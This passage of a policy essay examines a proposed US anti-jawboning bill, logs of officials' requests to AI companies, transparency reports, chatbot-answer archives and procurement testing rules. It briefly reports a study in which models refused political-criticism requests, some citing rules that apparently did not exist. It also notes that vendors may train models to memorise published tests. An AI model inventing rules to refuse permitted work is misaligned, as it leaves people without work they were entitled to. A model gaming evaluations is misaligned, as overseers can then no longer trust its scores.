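An ordinary user, such as the student whose chatbot stopped ranking presidents after an official threatened its maker, would gain less. Congress can give her a right to sue, but the Constitution would still require her to show an injury and its cause. If the government moved to dismiss her case, the judge could allow 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, with one extension of up to 30 more. That might produce an email proving the cause, but the Murthy plaintiffs lost even with more than 26,000 pages of records. Her damages would also be tiny, since she lost only a chatbot's answer to a question.

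The bill may also deter officials less than Creeley hoped, because the government would pay for employees' legal defense and any damages unless a court found that they had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". But making officials pay for honest misjudgments would be worse, because cautious employees might stop telling companies about false election dates.

The bill defines coercion broadly enough to include implying a possible "unfavorable action". Judges would weigh eight factors, including three from Vullo: the message's wording, the sender's authority over the recipient, and any mention of consequences. They would also consider whether the message was private, whether it led the company to act against its own policies, and whether it disclaimed legal force. A disclaimer shouldn't count for much. In written testimony for the first hearing, Volokh argued that if coercion were a serious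 concern, officials would need considerably more than the standard disclaimer the federal cybersecurity agency had put in its emails to platforms.

Several kinds of pressure described earlier would remain lawful under the bill or outside its reach:

- It binds only federal officials, so Andrew Bailey's letters would not have violated it. Missouri's attorney general could even use it to sue Washington.
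- It exempts lawful investigations that don't violate the First Amendment. The Federal Trade Commission would surely invoke that exemption for a demand like the one it sent NewsGuard, though it would have to prove that the exemption applied.
- It exempts directions about an agency's own use of a system. The Park Service could tell a vendor to delete the line about the harm monuments cause from its own chatbot, but could not threaten the vendor to get the public version changed.

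Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the AI provisions. She argued that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, no federal AI law would support the request, and the company could sue. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that Cruz disagreed but promised to keep working with her on AI. Cantwell's example overstates the problem, because the bill prohibits coercion and a plain request is not coercion. But a company that depends on the department for permits or contracts might take almost any request as a threat, and officials dealing with dangerous information need to know in advance what they may say.

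A rival bill from Senator Rand Paul would be much harder to defend. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), it would forbid federal employees even to "encourage" or "request" that a provider censor speech. To show what such a rule could outlaw, Volokh cites a New York City welfare official who in 1980 asked department stores to stop selling a board game that mocked people on public assistance. An appeals court found no violation because the official had made a sincere argument and threatened nobody. Under a rule like Paul's, a federal official who sent a similar request to an online provider would break the law.

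The committee approved the Cruz-Wyden bill by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, 2026, with three Democrats, Brian Schatz, Ed Markey and Jacky Rosen, joining all the Republicans. The committee narrowed the exemption for investigations to those under federal law. It rejected, by 15 to 13, an amendment from Cantwell that would have removed the references to communications with AI providers and the public database of officials' messages, and required a judge to find that any consent decree was in the public interest. The proposal for a judge's review is worth reconsidering after the 2026 Missouri settlement, in which the two sides had little left to dispute. No vote by the full Senate has been reported.

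### A public log of officials' requests

The database may help chatbot users more than the right to sue, because people can't challenge pressure they never hear about. At least every 120 days, federal agencies would have to report their communications, including phone calls, with AI providers about a system's outputs. A public website would summarize each communication and identify every request for a change, "whether implied or express". The director of the White House science office, who would run the website, could redact material exempt under freedom-of-information law, but senior members of both parties on two committees would see the full record.

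The log would give auditors the date and subject of each request, which they need to choose a starting point and decide which answers to compare. If an agency had asked OpenAI in March to change its answers on vaccines, auditors could look for a shift in those answers in April and compare them with answers to other medical questions.

Officials who make improper threats are the least likely to report them. The bill tries to address this by having each agency's inspector general conduct an audit every two years and by letting companies file complaints. But an auditor can't easily find a phone call that neither side wrote down, and a company that wants a contract may not complain. The log would also omit anything covered by the exemptions for investigations and for an agency's own use of a system. If officials asked a vendor to change the government's chatbot and the vendor made the same change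 for all its users, the public might never see the request.

FIRE has drafted its own disclosure law for social-media companies. But Creeley told the senators that "transparency is not enough", because an official who expects no penalty may not mind being found out.

### What companies disclose

Companies could publish the same information and include demands from states and foreign governments that a federal log would miss. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's government requests report already count government demands for user data, but neither gives a figure for demands to change a model's answers.

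| Type of request | OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' content, such as prompts and answers | 146 | 2 |
| Other account data | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency requests | 28 | 0 |
| Changes to a model's answers | No figure | No figure |

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on posts, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in July 2026. The paper calls on AI companies to disclose government requests at every stage from training to release, and to explain how they responded. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove posts.

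An entry recording a government request could be short. After Grok gave false ballot deadlines, X could have written that five secretaries of state asked on August 5, 2024, for a link to CanIVote.org, and that the company added a link to Vote.gov by August 21. Informal pressure is harder to record because companies would need a common rule on whether a senator's angry post counts as a request. Without one, each company would choose the rule that made it look most independent.

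The Board also wants companies to tell users when legal restrictions, company policy or government pressure influenced an answer. Its own study shows why this would be useful. Researchers in Australia asked ten models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to write a protest flyer. Other models cited rules that apparently didn't exist.

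But the Board could not determine what caused the difference, and a developer might not know either. Facebook can attach a notice to a post because someone decided to remove that post. If a developer retrains a model partly to please an official, the training may affect thousands of answers to different degrees. Notices are practical for filters and explicit instructions if the company writes them itself, because a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

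Publishing system prompts would expose some changes that companies don't announce. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for releasing both its prompts and the specifications for how its models should behave. Metaxa and Engler describe the industry's practice on prompt changes as inconsistent. A useful rule would require companies to publish a dated copy of every version and to give notice whenever they replace a model without changing its name.

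A company could comply and still hide a political change by making it in post-training or a filter. A vague notice such as "improved handling of sensitive topics" could describe either a correction or a concession to an official, so companies should include sample answers from before and after the change.

### An archive of chatbot answers

In an August 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler propose a continuing record of chatbot answers that doesn't depend on what companies choose to reveal. Researchers would question many models every day or week, in different languages and on different devices, and save the answers. If such a record had existed in July 2025, anyone could have checked whether the ranking of presidents changed after Bailey's letters.

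Collecting answers from AI models is fairly inexpensive. Cen and colleagues spent about $44,300, including free credits, to collect 16 million answers in 2024, or roughly 0.28 cents each. At that price, asking ten models 500 questions 20 times a week would produce 5.2 million answers a year for about $14,400. Asking in ten languages would raise that to about $144,000. Staff, web search and tests of the public apps would be extra, and could cost far more than the answers.

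Metaxa and Engler ask companies for cheaper access and foundations for shared infrastructure. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, because some social-media companies have used legal threats to discourage public-interest research. They hope a future administration will fund the work through the National Science Foundation.

Federal funding would let officials cut off an archive that embarrassed them. Conservatives may also not accept scoring by Metaxa and Engler, who call Trump's order "misguided and harmful" and doubt that political neutrality necessarily benefits the public. The archive should therefore publish its questions and raw answers so that people who disagree with the scores can redo them. Even a trusted archive could show only what changed and when, so it would be most useful alongside a log of officials' requests.

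### Narrower buying rules

Agencies could reduce the pressure in their contracts by requiring less of vendors. Under a narrow rule, an agency would test accuracy on its own tasks, publish the benchmarks, and apply the vendor's duties only to the version of the system configured for the government. Companies and their trade groups proposed parts of this approach in comments on the General Services Administration's AI clause.

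The Park Service could have its historians write 1,000 questions with documented answers to test its battlefield chatbot. The vendor would know what it had to achieve, and no official would need to decide whether a model's training contained an ideology. The remark about hurtful statues would probably pass an accuracy test, so the agency would also need a plain instruction to answer only the question asked, which would exclude praise for the statue as well.

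Vendors can train for a published test, and a model that has memorized the answers may score well and then fail with real visitors. The Park Service could publish 500 of its questions, keep the other 500 secret until after the test, and write new ones for the next round. If a model scored 96 percent on the published half and 81 percent on the secret half, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance, provided the two halves were equally difficult.

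Training for this kind of test is also less harmful than training for a neutrality test, which may only teach the model to hedge. A vendor that teaches its model more battlefield history improves the product.

Confining the duties to the government's version would make spillover less likely, but a small developer that can't afford a second model might still change its only one. Agencies can't adopt this limit on their own because Trump's order requires them to buy models "developed in accordance with" the Unbiased AI Principles. He or a successor would have to amend the order, or Congress would have to override it.

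### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If the Cruz-Wyden bill hasn't passed by then, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again in a committee Cruz no longer leads. Cantwell, who would normally succeed him, opposed both the bill's AI provisions and its log.

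The bill's supporters disagree about whom it is meant to restrain. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026), conservative groups cite the Biden administration's pressure on Facebook and Twitter. Wyden's leading example is Trump's threats over late-night television. Techdirt's Mike Masnick rejects Cruz's account of the Biden years but likes the bill, and expects it to bring many lawsuits against the Trump administration.

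The Republicans' votes in September are better evidence of principle than the three Democrats', because the bill would immediately restrict a Republican administration. The Republicans may also have been thinking ahead. Calvert quotes Cruz's warning that letting the government punish broadcasters for their views "will end up bad for conservatives". However, a committee vote carries little political risk, and the bill would still need Trump's signature or a congressional override of his veto.

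Democrats will now have the subpoena power that Jim Jordan used to investigate the Biden administration. They could ask developers for communications with the White House about "woke AI", which Jordan's 2025 inquiry did not request. This could reveal whether the order changed any public model, but it could also push companies to make their models give answers that Democrats prefer.

The bill would do little about that second danger. Its definition of an agency excludes Congress, and its reference to officers and employees probably doesn't cover elected members, so a committee chair could press a developer about its chatbot without logging the request. Democrats who want the White House's messages made public could publish their own messages to the same companies without a new law.
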